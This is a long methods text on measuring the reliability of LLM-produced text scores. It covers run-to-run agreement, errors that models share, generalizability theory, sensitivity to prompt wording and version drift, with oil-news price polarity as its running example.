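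Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Megahed and colleagues used that setting to have 14 LLMs classify the likely effect of 1,350 financial news articles on the company's share price the next day as positive or negative, five times per article. Most models gave the same label all five times for 88% to 98% of the articles. The lowest figure was 76%, for a small DeepSeek model.

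The labels also matched those of a commercial news service for 76% to 88% of articles, depending on the model. But when the models predicted that a share would beat the S&P 500 index the next day, they were right only 50% to 54% of the time. They may still have read the news correctly, since prices adjust quickly to public information and an expert might have done no better. But nobody could have told from the agreement between runs that the labels would fail at the task named in the prompt.

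### The baseball survey

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, published by the data company Dimension Labs in April 2026, shows how stable scores can be consistently wrong about what they are meant to estimate. GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 post-game comments from baseball fans and estimated the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the experience. The company ran the prompt three times. Any two runs gave the same score for 87% of the comments, and all three matched for 80.9%. Almost every remaining difference was a single point.

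In all three runs, however, the estimates averaged 0.96 points below the fans' own ratings. Averaging the runs would therefore leave the gap unchanged. Adding 0.96 points to every estimate wouldn't work well either, because the gap's size and direction depend on the rating. The estimates were 1.64 points too low for fans who had given a 7 or 8, and 1.20 points too high for those who had given 0 to 2.

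Dimension Labs argues that the gap reflects a difference in constructs. Fans rate the whole day but tend to write about what stood out, often a complaint. One fan gave the day a 10 and wrote that everything was great, but complained about paying $40 for parking. GPT-4.1 estimated 5 in every run. The prompt asked for the fan's own rating, so the estimate was wrong by five points, though 5 may be reasonable as a measure of the complaint. The company acknowledges that the model may also give negative words too much weight or avoid the ends of the scale.

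The paper draws stronger conclusions about reliability than three runs can support. It calls the agreement exceptional compared with the typical kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 between human coders. But those kappas measure agreement between different people, so a fairer benchmark for repeated runs of one model would be the same person rating the same comments twice. The paper also concludes that a single run is enough and that any later change in the scores must reflect a change in what fans write. A single run is enough if the only concern is random variation between runs. But the company didn't vary the prompt or the model, so it can't rule out that changing either one later would change the scores.

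### Other models as second coders

Bojić and colleagues compared agreement among people with agreement among models. In 2024, 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, individually rated 100 short texts on scales from 1 to 5, using 25 texts for each of four properties. Eight LLM variants rated the same texts. The figures below are Krippendorff's alphas, averaged over random subsets of each group.

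| Property | People | LLM variants |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The high alphas for sentiment partly reflect the choice of texts. The researchers wrote or adapted sentences, such as "I hate everything about this product," to cover the whole scale. News articles about oil are rarely this clear, so the same models would probably agree less on them.

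For political leaning and emotional intensity, the models agreed with each other more than people did, possibly because they applied the definitions more consistently. But the eight model variants were hardly separate coders, since five came from OpenAI and two of those were GPT-4o with different prompts. The people worked in 18 European countries and may have had different ideas of what counts as left or right. For emotional intensity, the models also gave lower scores than people, averaging 3.19 compared with 3.44, so their alpha of 0.85 can't show that their scores were at the right level.

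Sarcasm produced low agreement in both groups. Several models' own ratings of the sarcasm texts were also inconsistent across three successive days. Repeating a run can therefore expose a problem if the scores differ, but matching scores don't rule one out.

### Errors that coders share

Agreement between two models from different companies would be strong evidence if the models made unrelated mistakes. A study of speed dating, *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024), suggests that coders can agree for the wrong reasons even when one is a model and the other is a person. ChatGPT read transcripts from 964 speed dates and predicted how well each had gone. Human judges also rated transcripts, and the researchers knew which couples had exchanged contact details.

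Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, points out that ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the actual outcome at only about 0.12. If the two sets of ratings were related only through the outcome, they would correlate at about 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.01, so nearly all of their agreement must have come from something else. According to Pita, part of it arose because both the model and the people took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

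The coders' agreement would have misled a researcher who wanted to predict matches. The coders may still have correctly judged how attracted the couples sounded, but that only helps a researcher who wants to measure how a conversation sounds. The outcome may be a poor test of those judgments, because people don't always exchange numbers with someone they like.

Models trained on similar text can learn the same shortcut. Pita describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained several models to judge whether one sentence logically follows from another. In the training examples, sentences that shared most of their words usually had that relationship. When tested on cases where this clue gave the wrong answer, the models still followed it and got fewer than 10% right, when guessing would have scored 50%. They would have agreed with each other on most of those wrong answers.

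Models can share severity too. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, the median total score was 19 from ChatGPT and 18 from both Claude and Gemini, compared with 16 from human raters. The three models come from different companies, but comparing them only with each other would have hidden the fact that all were more generous than people. (It wouldn't settle who was right.)

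The broadest evidence comes from *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), in which 16 LLMs rated the quality of teaching in transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to those of trained experts. Hardy and Kim attribute this to shared training, since the internet text that models learn from contains almost no real classroom talk. Some of the models' extra agreement may also come from having the same limited information, because they saw only transcripts while the experts had watched videos of the lessons.

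They also compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. If agreement between models were a sign of accuracy, keeping only the lessons on which three models gave the same rating should have improved the match with pupils' learning. It often made the match worse. The learning estimates are noisy and depend on much more than one lesson, which could explain a weak match, but noise alone doesn't explain why unanimous ratings often did worse than ordinary ones.

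Models can agree because they share an error or because they all read the text correctly, and the agreement coefficient does not distinguish the two. The possibility of shared errors does not mean that they explain most agreement. On a sentence like "I absolutely love this place!", a shared correct reading is a much better explanation.

### Separating the sources of variation

An alpha calculated between runs counts only run-to-run variation as error, and an alpha calculated between models with one prompt doesn't measure how much the prompt affects scores. Generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to study raters and exam tasks, estimates several sources of variation together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial for applied linguists, applies it to LLM scores.

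The researcher begins by deciding which prompts and models would have been equally acceptable for the study. For oil-price polarity, these might be any wording of the same codebook entry and any capable current model. The researcher then draws a few of each, has every model score every text with every prompt, and repeats each combination several times. The score for text $t$ with prompt $q$, model $m$ and run $r$ is the sum

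$$x_{tqmr} = \mu + \nu_t + \nu_q + \nu_m + \nu_{tq} + \nu_{tm} + \nu_{qm} + \nu_{tqm} + \nu_{tqmr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\nu_t$ is how far a text's score, averaged over all acceptable prompts and models, lies from $\mu$. $\nu_q$ and $\nu_m$ are the severity of a prompt and a model. Terms with more than one subscript letter are interactions. For example, $\nu_{tm}$ is large if one model scores a text about a pipeline attack unusually high after allowing for that model's general severity. The last term is variation between runs, along with anything left unexplained.

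Kishore simulated data for 120 requests that learners of English might write to a professor, asking for more time on an assignment. Three imaginary models score each request for appropriateness from 0 to 5, using four prompts and five runs per prompt, for a total of 7,200 scores. Because Kishore chose the effect sizes, the results show how the method works but are not evidence about real models. Software estimated the variances as follows.

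| Source | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Differences between texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | Severity of prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | Severity of models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Text × prompt | Prompts rank texts differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Text × model | Models rank texts differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | A prompt's severity depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
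| Text × prompt × model | Combinations rank texts differently | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and remainder | Runs give different scores | 0.108 | 6.7% |

### Relative and absolute error

Which variances count as error depends on the use of the scores. Severity doesn't affect the ranking of texts, so relative error contains only the terms that can change how texts compare with each other. If the final score averages $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination, the relative error variance is

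$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{tq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tqmr}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

Absolute error also includes severity, which matters for a cutoff or for a comparison with a study that used another prompt:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m}$$

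The generalizability coefficient is the variance between texts divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance. The dependability coefficient uses the absolute error variance instead. These coefficients correspond to the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC, but account for several kinds of error.

For one prompt, one model and one run, the relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108, or 0.386. The generalizability coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. The dependability coefficient is lower, at 0.67, because it also includes severity, which adds 0.139 to the error.

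But in the same data, the median alpha between runs of one configuration is about 0.93. The two figures differ because every run of a configuration repeats the same interactions between text, prompt and model, so comparing runs counts these interactions as real differences between texts. Moving the three interaction variances from the error to the signal gives (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475, which is 0.93.

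The same formulas show what a researcher would gain from more calls to the models.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

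Using two prompts with each of two models takes four calls and gives 0.88, while five runs of one configuration give only 0.78. Even unlimited runs would give only 0.80, because repetition reduces only the last term of the relative error. Adding models helps most here because differences in how models rank texts are the largest source of error. By the same formula, four models with one prompt would give 0.89, slightly more than two of each. The best combination could be quite different with real scores, so a researcher has to estimate the variances before choosing one.

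### Fixed or random models

These figures treat the models as random, meaning as a sample from a larger group of models the researcher could have used. A researcher can instead treat them as fixed and make claims only about the scores these particular models would give. Each model's way of ranking the texts is then part of what the study measures, so the text × model variance, divided by the number of models, counts as signal instead of error.

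In Kishore's example, this raises the coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98, and the coefficient for a single configuration from 0.74 to 0.84. If the researcher also fixes the prompt, the single-configuration coefficient becomes 0.93, the same as the agreement between runs. The high alpha therefore supports only the very narrow claim that another run of this model with this prompt would give similar scores. Most readers of an oil-news index want to know about the news itself, and would be concerned if another competent model scored it differently.

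However, there is a practical argument for treating models as fixed, because three are too few to represent all capable models. In the example, the 95% interval for variation in model severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends either reporting such intervals or limiting the claim to the models used. Prompts are easier to add, and the tutorial suggests using six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed to be equivalent.

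Generalizability theory can't detect an error that every configuration shares. To show this, Kishore made all the simulated models favor longer requests more than the simulated human raters did. The average score across the twelve prompt and model combinations still correlated with the average human score at 0.88, and the two had almost the same mean. The bias appeared only when the tutorial compared the gap between model and human scores with text length. The gap widened by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. In the table of variances, this bias is included in the 1.089 attributed to texts, which makes the scores look more reliable.

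### Variance studies on real scores

Real data confirm that raters can be similarly severe and still rank texts differently. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained people and seven LLMs score 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. The LLMs differed from one another less than the people did in average severity, but more in how they ranked the students. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for LLMs.

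Adding more LLMs didn't always improve reliability. On the email-writing tasks, the average rating from one person and two LLMs was less reliable than the average from one person and one LLM. Song and colleagues attribute this to weighting every rater equally, which meant the less reliable LLMs supplied two thirds of the average. The sample was small and the models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but a researcher can check for the same problem with current models before adding another to an average.

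Hardy and Kim analysed the squared gap between each standardized rating and the estimate of pupils' learning, rather than the variance of the ratings themselves. The choice of prompt on its own accounted for about 2% of the variation in that gap, and the choice of model for about 7%. The 95% interval for prompts ran from 0 to 58%, so the data are also compatible with a very large effect.

The small average effect also leaves out the interaction of model, prompt and transcript, which accounted for a further 14%. Changing the prompt made little difference to the typical size of the gap, but it changed which lessons a given model rated badly. A researcher who saw only the 2% might wrongly conclude that one prompt is as good as another for every text.

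Scoring more texts doesn't solve these problems. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, Messing (2026) showed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. The variances in Kishore's example show why. With 10,000 texts and one configuration, the usual standard error of the average score would be about 0.012 points. The severity of the chosen prompt and model has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, about thirty times as much, and adding texts doesn't reduce it. Messing roughly halved the error in estimating results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, by using variance estimates to decide how to spread a fixed number of calls.

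The oil-news scores give another reason not to rely on averaging over texts. The correlation between GPT-4o's and Llama's scores fell from 0.68 for article polarity to 0.53 for weekly polarity. If the models had disagreed at random from one article to the next, many of the disagreements would have cancelled out within each week, and the weekly correlation should have been higher, as long as the news itself differed from week to week. Differences in how the two models weighted articles by relevance may explain part of the fall, but a fall would also be expected if the models disagreed systematically about certain kinds of news that tend to arrive together.

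## Prompt wording as part of the instrument

Estimating how much scores vary between prompts only makes sense if every prompt specifies the same task. Content analysts rarely faced this problem with human coders, who worked from a single codebook and learned to apply it. A researcher using an LLM can turn one codebook into dozens of prompts that may each produce somewhat different scores.

### How a prompt differs from a codebook

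*Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data in Tasks Requiring Highly Specialized* (2023) matches steps in human coding with steps in prompting. Training coders corresponds to adding labeled examples to the prompt, and refining the guidelines corresponds to editing the prompt. In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) describes how human coders code a batch of texts, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and move on to the next batch. Törnberg recommends including the model in this process and keeping a "prompt codebook" that records the human guidelines with the exact prompt and model settings.

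The comparison with human coding is imperfect. A coder who is unsure whether a refinery fire is good or bad for the price of crude can ask, and will remember the answer for later articles about fires. A model that scores one article per call returns a number without clarification and retains nothing for the next article. The researcher can provide a code for unclear cases, but the model still has to recognise them.

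A model also calculates its answer from every token in the input, including the layout, the order of the instructions and the choice of examples. A trained coder would hardly notice a missing comma, but Barrie and colleagues cite work by Sclar and others showing that even punctuation can have a large effect on a model's answer.

Examples in a prompt may also work differently from examples used to train human coders. Pita describes a 2022 experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the labels on a prompt's examples with random ones. Performance fell by at most 5% across twelve model configurations, whereas people trained on random labels would presumably code badly. Pita infers that the examples mainly triggered associations the models already had. The tasks were simple and the models are now old, so current models may well learn more from examples.

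For Pita, the prompt is part of the measuring instrument. Törnberg's advice supports this view, since he treats a prompt as tailored to one model and usually favors separate instructions for people and models. But if the instructions differ, the scores may differ too, even when the person and the model read the article in the same way.

### Paraphrase or new instrument

A researcher can check whether a rewording is a true paraphrase by looking for an article that a careful reader, applying each version literally, would score differently under the two versions. The table applies this check to a prompt for scoring an article's effect on the price of WTI crude over the following week.

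| Change to the prompt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Rate the article" becomes "Score the article" | Paraphrase | No article deserves a different score |
| The definition moves from after the article to before it | Paraphrase | The order changes, but the rule doesn't |
| "Effect on the price of WTI crude" becomes "sentiment toward oil" | New instrument | A grim report of a pipeline attack could change sign |
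| "Over the next week" disappears | New instrument | A new oil discovery may matter in ten years but not next week |
| The scale changes from -1 to 1 into 0 to 10 | Same construct, new scale | Zero now means a sharp fall instead of no change |
| Five scored examples appear | Revised codebook | The examples settle cases that the definition left open |

People who know the codebook should decide whether a rewording is a paraphrase, and they should do so before seeing any scores. The model's scores can't be used to decide this, because the researcher wants to find out how similar those scores are across paraphrases. The researcher has the authority to define the construct but also has an interest in the outcome, so at least one judge should be someone else.

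The timing of checks on paraphrased prompts matters because researchers scrutinize unwelcome results more closely. Barrie and colleagues advise checking a paraphrase's meaning if stability falls below 0.8. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a researcher who checks only the wordings that disagree will remove some faulty wordings and keep others that are just as faulty but happen to agree.

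### The prompt stability score

Barrie and colleagues adapted reliability testing to prompts. They treat each repeated run, or each paraphrase of the prompt, as a separate coder, calculate Krippendorff's alpha, and call the result a prompt stability score. When the coders are paraphrases, the score measures how interchangeable the wordings are for one model.

The study covered six political science datasets, with two outcomes for each. The texts included tweets by US senators, *New York Times* articles and British party manifestos. In the first version, from July 2024, GPT-3.5 coded 100 randomly chosen texts 20 times for each outcome. The May 2026 version has 30 runs and about 3.1 million annotations in all.

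The paraphrases came from PEGASUS, a language model that can reword sentences. Its temperature was raised from 0.1 to 5.0 in twelve steps to produce wordings increasingly far from the original. The 2024 design called for ten paraphrases at each step. The instructions on the form of the answer stayed the same throughout, and GPT-3.5's temperature stayed at 0.1.

With the original prompts, most outcomes had an average stability above 0.8 across repeated runs. The ideology scale, on which the model placed manifestos from 1 (most left-wing) to 10 (most right-wing) on economic issues, was among the most stable. The tone of news articles was among the least stable when the sample included very long articles. When the prompts were reworded, the stability of the tone scores also fell below 0.8 or fluctuated, even with the paraphraser at a low setting.

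This doesn't show that models generally rate ideology more reliably than tone. The ideology test used interval alpha, which penalizes near misses less than the nominal alpha used in the news test. The news prompt also contained an inconsistency that a human coder would have asked about. It included an instruction to label the overall sentiment "as positive or negative", but then listed neutral as a third answer.

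Some of the instability came from formatting rather than meaning. When Barrie and colleagues removed replies in the wrong format, stability improved substantially for one set of survey answers. They then retested the four weakest outcomes, including both versions of news tone, on the newer GPT-4o-mini. Its results were more stable overall, but not for predicting how people had voted from profiles that omitted their party and ideology. Those profiles may contain too little information.

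### How poor paraphrases distort the score

Many of the machine-made paraphrases change the task. The original prompt for tweets about Donald Trump was to identify the stance towards him that a political scientist would see in the text. At the lowest setting, the paraphraser turned this into "The text provided was from a Donald Trump account." Another version was about the stance a political scientist would take towards Trump, which has nothing to do with the tweet. At a high setting, a prompt about populism became "If it contains populist language, you've been told."

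One broken wording can lower alpha a great deal. Suppose the model gives 100 texts identical yes-or-no codes under four good wordings, with 50 texts coded yes, but a fifth wording is so garbled that the model always answers no. On each of the 50 yes texts, 4 of the 10 pairs of wordings disagree, so observed disagreement across all 100 texts is 0.20. Of the 500 codes, 40% are yes, so expected disagreement is 0.48. Alpha therefore falls from 1 to 1 - 0.20/0.48, or 0.58.

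The procedure can also overstate stability. For the Trump tweets, the published prompts for the lowest setting contain only two different wordings, the original and the broken one. If the paraphraser produced the same sentence repeatedly, the copies counted as separate coders that nearly always agreed. In some tasks, the fixed answer instructions also repeated the key term. For example, every version of the populism prompt included the instruction to answer 1 if the text contained populist language, so the prompt still named the construct even when the paraphrase was garbled.

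Barrie and colleagues defend automatic paraphrasing because it stops researchers from picking only the wordings that make their prompt look stable. Their software allows manual edits, which they say researchers should justify and disclose. Screening the paraphrases by hand before any scoring would remove the faulty ones and keep most of this protection.

### The reversal on authority

Pita gives examples of prompt changes with much larger effects. The examples use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care (concern about suffering) and authority (respect for leaders and tradition). When Rathje and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. When Bulla and colleagues showed GPT-4 all the foundations at once and asked which applied, it marked far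 too many comments as authority, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were correct.

These results come from two different studies, so differences between the texts or the human coders may explain part of the contrast. Abdurahman and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by testing two prompts on the same comments. Without examples in the prompt, the model coded authority 96% more often than people did, and with examples it coded authority 38% less often. Depending on the prompt, a researcher could have reported that appeals to authority were widespread or fairly rare.

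Codes for care stayed stable under the same kinds of change. People also found care easier to code. The best human annotator had an F1 score of 0.87 for care and 0.67 for authority, while the best model reached only 0.25 for authority.

Pita calls these changes rewording, but they do more than paraphrase the prompt. Asking about all the foundations together can lead the model to compare them, and examples add information about the boundaries of each one. The results are strong evidence that prompt design can change a measurement, but weaker evidence that synonyms can. They are also categorical codes from older models, so they can't show how much a continuous polarity score would change with current models.

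### Evidence that wording matters little

*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its software, GABRIEL, sends texts to OpenAI's GPT models with a standard prompt and a short definition of each attribute, such as how populist a speech is, and gets back a rating from 0 to 100. Two of the three researchers did this work at OpenAI.

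*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* mentions a test of GPT on more than 1,000 human-labeled tasks together with the conclusion that the results don't depend on the exact prompting strategy. The wording test was separate and much smaller, though mentioning the two together could suggest that it covered all 1,000 tasks. Those tasks were yes-or-no classifications, on which the best models had a median accuracy of 85%.

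In the wording test, GPT rated 300 passages from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, using 100 rewritten versions of the standard prompt. The rewrites kept the task but varied widely in style and length. One had 32 words, while another had 563 and began "Peruse thou the whole of the foregoing text with utmost diligence". The average correlation between ratings from the rewrites and ratings from the standard prompt ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for focus on foreign policy. It was 0.89 or higher for eight of the ten attributes, and very short prompts did about as well as long ones.

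Asirvatham and colleagues then varied the definitions instead of the prompt, writing 100 definitions of each attribute that were all meant to express the same concept. They compared the ratings with those from a prompt that only named the attribute. Nine of the ten correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99, and the tenth, for anger towards the other party, was 0.64. The researchers suggest that this concept may be more ambiguous, or that the passages contained too little anger to measure well.

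Consistent scores across rewordings are useful only if the model still responds to changes in meaning, which the same study also tested. GPT wrote 3,000 pro-environment tweets, a third each about clean energy, plants and landscapes, and animals. With no definition, the animal tweets scored an average of 85 for being pro-environment. When the definition restricted the attribute to clean energy, the animal tweets scored 6, while the clean-energy tweets stayed at 93, so the model had clearly applied the definition. But each tweet was written to be about one subject, and Halterman and Keith found that models given a codebook definition that departs from common usage may fall back on the common meaning. Articles that mix several subjects give a model more chances to do so.

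### Why the findings differ

Differences between the prompts explain much of the conflict. The rewrites for GABRIEL preserved the task, the machine-made paraphrases often did not, and the moral-foundations studies changed the task or added examples.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), GPT-3.5 coded comments that passed a moral verdict on someone's behavior. Without examples, its alpha against human labels was only 0.14, and adding 14 labeled comments to the prompt raised it substantially. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did reasonably well without examples, so the choice of prompt mattered less for them.

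Some constructs also leave less room for interpretation than others. Almost any reader can tell whether a speech is about foreign policy, but identifying isolationism requires a judgement about what the speaker wants. Pita expects ordinary positive and negative sentiment to need little explanation, because the words themselves signal it. That may be true of tone, but it isn't true of price polarity, where a model has to infer that a destroyed pipeline raises the price.

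The choice of statistic could also explain a good deal. A prompt that lowered every speech's rating by 15 points would still correlate perfectly with the standard prompt. The reversal on authority was a change in how many comments passed the model's threshold. A wording that made the model stricter could cause such a reversal without changing which comments ranked highest on authority. High correlations can therefore occur alongside large swings in the number of codes. The average rating under each of the 100 prompts would show whether GABRIEL's ratings shifted in this way.

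The correlations also compare each rewrite with GABRIEL's own prompt, while two independent researchers would each write their own. If the scores from two wordings each correlate at 0.90 with those from the standard prompt, and their departures from it are unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.81. For isolationism, the same calculation gives 0.58. Part of the difference between wordings would be ordinary variation between runs, which a test should measure separately.

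Evidence on continuous scores is therefore encouraging for clear attributes, recent models and uses that depend on how texts rank. However, the speech test's ten attributes did not include uncertainty or the expected effect on a price, and Jo and colleagues found that changing the rating scale alone could change sentiment scores. Asking the model to choose between pairs of texts may help. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* reports that Licht and colleagues found pairwise choices less sensitive to the prompt than ratings of single texts.

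### A paraphrase test for price polarity

A researcher who plans an index of oil-price polarity can test the wording before scoring the full collection. The codebook entry, the scale, the answer format, any examples, the model and its settings all stay fixed. Only the instruction varies. Three possible versions are:

- P: "Score the article's likely effect on the price of WTI crude over the next week."
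- Q: "How far is the news in this article likely to push WTI crude up or down over the coming week?"
- R: "What does this article imply for the WTI crude price in the next seven days?"

The researcher might write eight versions of the prompt and have two people who know the codebook reject any that change the codebook's meaning. The model then scores 200 randomly chosen articles three times with each remaining version, which takes up to 4,800 calls. The researcher can then compare agreement between versions with agreement between repeated runs of the same version. If alpha is 0.95 between runs of the same version but 0.80 between versions, most of the disagreement between versions comes from the wording.

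The invented scores below show what the test can find.

| Article | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major exporter loses supply | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Output cuts extended slightly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Monthly output flat | 0.0 | -0.2 | 0.0 |
| Fire closes a refinery | -0.4 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| Large output cut ends suddenly | -0.8 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Average | 0.04 | -0.16 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with P | | 1.00 | 0.86 |
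| Alpha with P | | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Alpha for all three versions together is 0.84, which is above the customary threshold of 0.800 but hides two problems. Q is more severe than P by 0.2 on every article. This barely lowers alpha because the articles differ so much, but weekly averages usually vary far less than single articles. If those averages mostly fall between 0 and 0.3, a shift of 0.2 is two thirds of the range. Changing from P to Q halfway through would therefore badly distort the series.

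R agrees with P except on the refinery fire, where its score has the opposite sign, probably because the codebook doesn't say how to score refinery closures. The researcher should add a rule for closures to the codebook, revise all the prompt versions to match, and repeat the test on new articles. If several good versions still disagree, averaging their scores reduces the influence of any one wording, and calculating the index separately for each version shows how much the conclusions depend on wording.

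### Choosing the wording after seeing the results

Trying out prompts is risky even when the scores are stable. *They are uncultured* (2024) compared 31 prompts for finding harmful content in conversations written by LLMs, checking each against human labels. The prompts differed in features such as the answer categories, the role given to the model and the use of examples. Asking GPT-4 for a rating on a four-point scale and converting it to yes or no worked better than asking for yes or no directly, which few people would have guessed.

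Such a search is a reasonable way to find a good prompt, but the best prompt's accuracy on the texts used to choose it is probably too high. Suppose 31 prompts are all 80% accurate and the researcher tests them on 100 texts. Each measured accuracy would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 88% on average. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Under Törnberg's rule, the researcher avoids this inflation by finishing the prompt before measuring its accuracy on human-coded texts that were not used to develop it.

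A researcher who chooses a prompt because its scores predict oil prices is selecting for the finding the study is supposed to test. If an index had no real link to prices, ten unrelated versions of it would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The chance is lower for versions from similar prompts because their scores are closely related, but even at a reliability alpha of 0.95, a small change in scores can change whether a borderline result is significant. The researcher should therefore fix the wording before linking any scores to prices, keep a record of every prompt tried, and report the results for all the wordings that the judges accepted.

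## Changes of model during or after a study

Even with the same prompt, a researcher can get different scores for the same texts a year later because the model or the service running it has changed. This change in scores is called version drift. In a weekly oil-news index, it can look exactly like a change in the news.

### How version drift differs from human drift

Human coders drift too. They tire, become more lenient or slowly reinterpret a rule after many hard cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) notes that research on essay marking documented rater drift long before LLMs existed. A supervisor can have coders rescore some early texts and retrain anyone whose scores have changed. A coder can also explain the change, for example by saying that in May she stopped treating refinery fires as bullish.

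Unlike a human coder, a model doesn't tire, and its scores usually change in a single step that affects every later text. If five people share the coding, they drift at different times and their drifts partly cancel out, but nothing offsets the drift of a single model that scores everything. The researcher also can't correct a commercial model's drift by coaching it, as they could with a person. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* adds that a team can replace a coder who leaves by training someone else with the same guidelines, whereas nobody can guarantee that a retired model's successor will score texts the same way. A model does have the advantage that a researcher can rerun the old version on any text while it remains available, whereas a human coder can't go back to reading texts as they did earlier in the study.

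Four different situations can disturb a series of scores, and rescoring old texts reveals only some of them.

| Situation | What changes | Does rescoring old texts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen upgrade | The model | Yes |
| Unannounced service change | The model, its settings or the software running it | Yes, if the researcher rescores while the change lasts |
| Retired model | Access to the model | The replacement's scores can be compared only with stored ones |
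| Fixed model, new language or events | The texts | No |

### Choosing a newer version

The best controlled evidence on upgrades comes from essay marking. In an audit dated August 2026, Sunkavalli had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 student essays. These models allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer version. The results below come from the 977 essays in Portuguese, which are scored from 0 to 1,000.

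| Change of version | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 | No clear change |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance could explain. They were hard to detect from the correlations with human scores, which lay between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average essay score fell by 133 points.

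Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that upgrades would change severity but not agreement. However, agreement changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which falls when one coder is harsher than another, so the shift in severity probably caused part of the change in agreement.

The sizes of these shifts don't carry over to oil news. They didn't even carry over from the Portuguese essays to the English ones, where several models' severity relative to human markers was quite different. Because the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, each comparison may also reflect changes in the surrounding software. But the audit shows that an upgrade can change scores substantially while barely changing their correlation with human coding.

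Later models show the same pattern. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had LLMs review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10% that way, and no paper moved up. Yet on another 57 papers, the two versions' percentile rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 or 0.94 for two runs of the same version. The versions still disagreed when the prompt included the acceptance rate of about 30%. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then favored 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favored 12%.

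Guo also tested whether the newer version was simply giving lower scores for the same criticisms. Guo removed the scores from both versions' written reviews and had each version rate all the reviews. Averaged over the two raters, the share rated on the accept side was 35 percentage points lower for the newer version's reviews than for the older version's. Much of the drift therefore came from what the newer version criticised. A formula that converts one scale into another can't recover a judgement that the new model no longer makes.

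Some upgrades change little. Of the 11 upgrades between consecutive generations that Guo examined, six lowered the accept share by 25 points or more and five changed it by no more than 12. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports that open models also vary, with scores on a set of trust benchmarks changing by about 6 to 9 percentage points on average between neighbouring releases of four model families.

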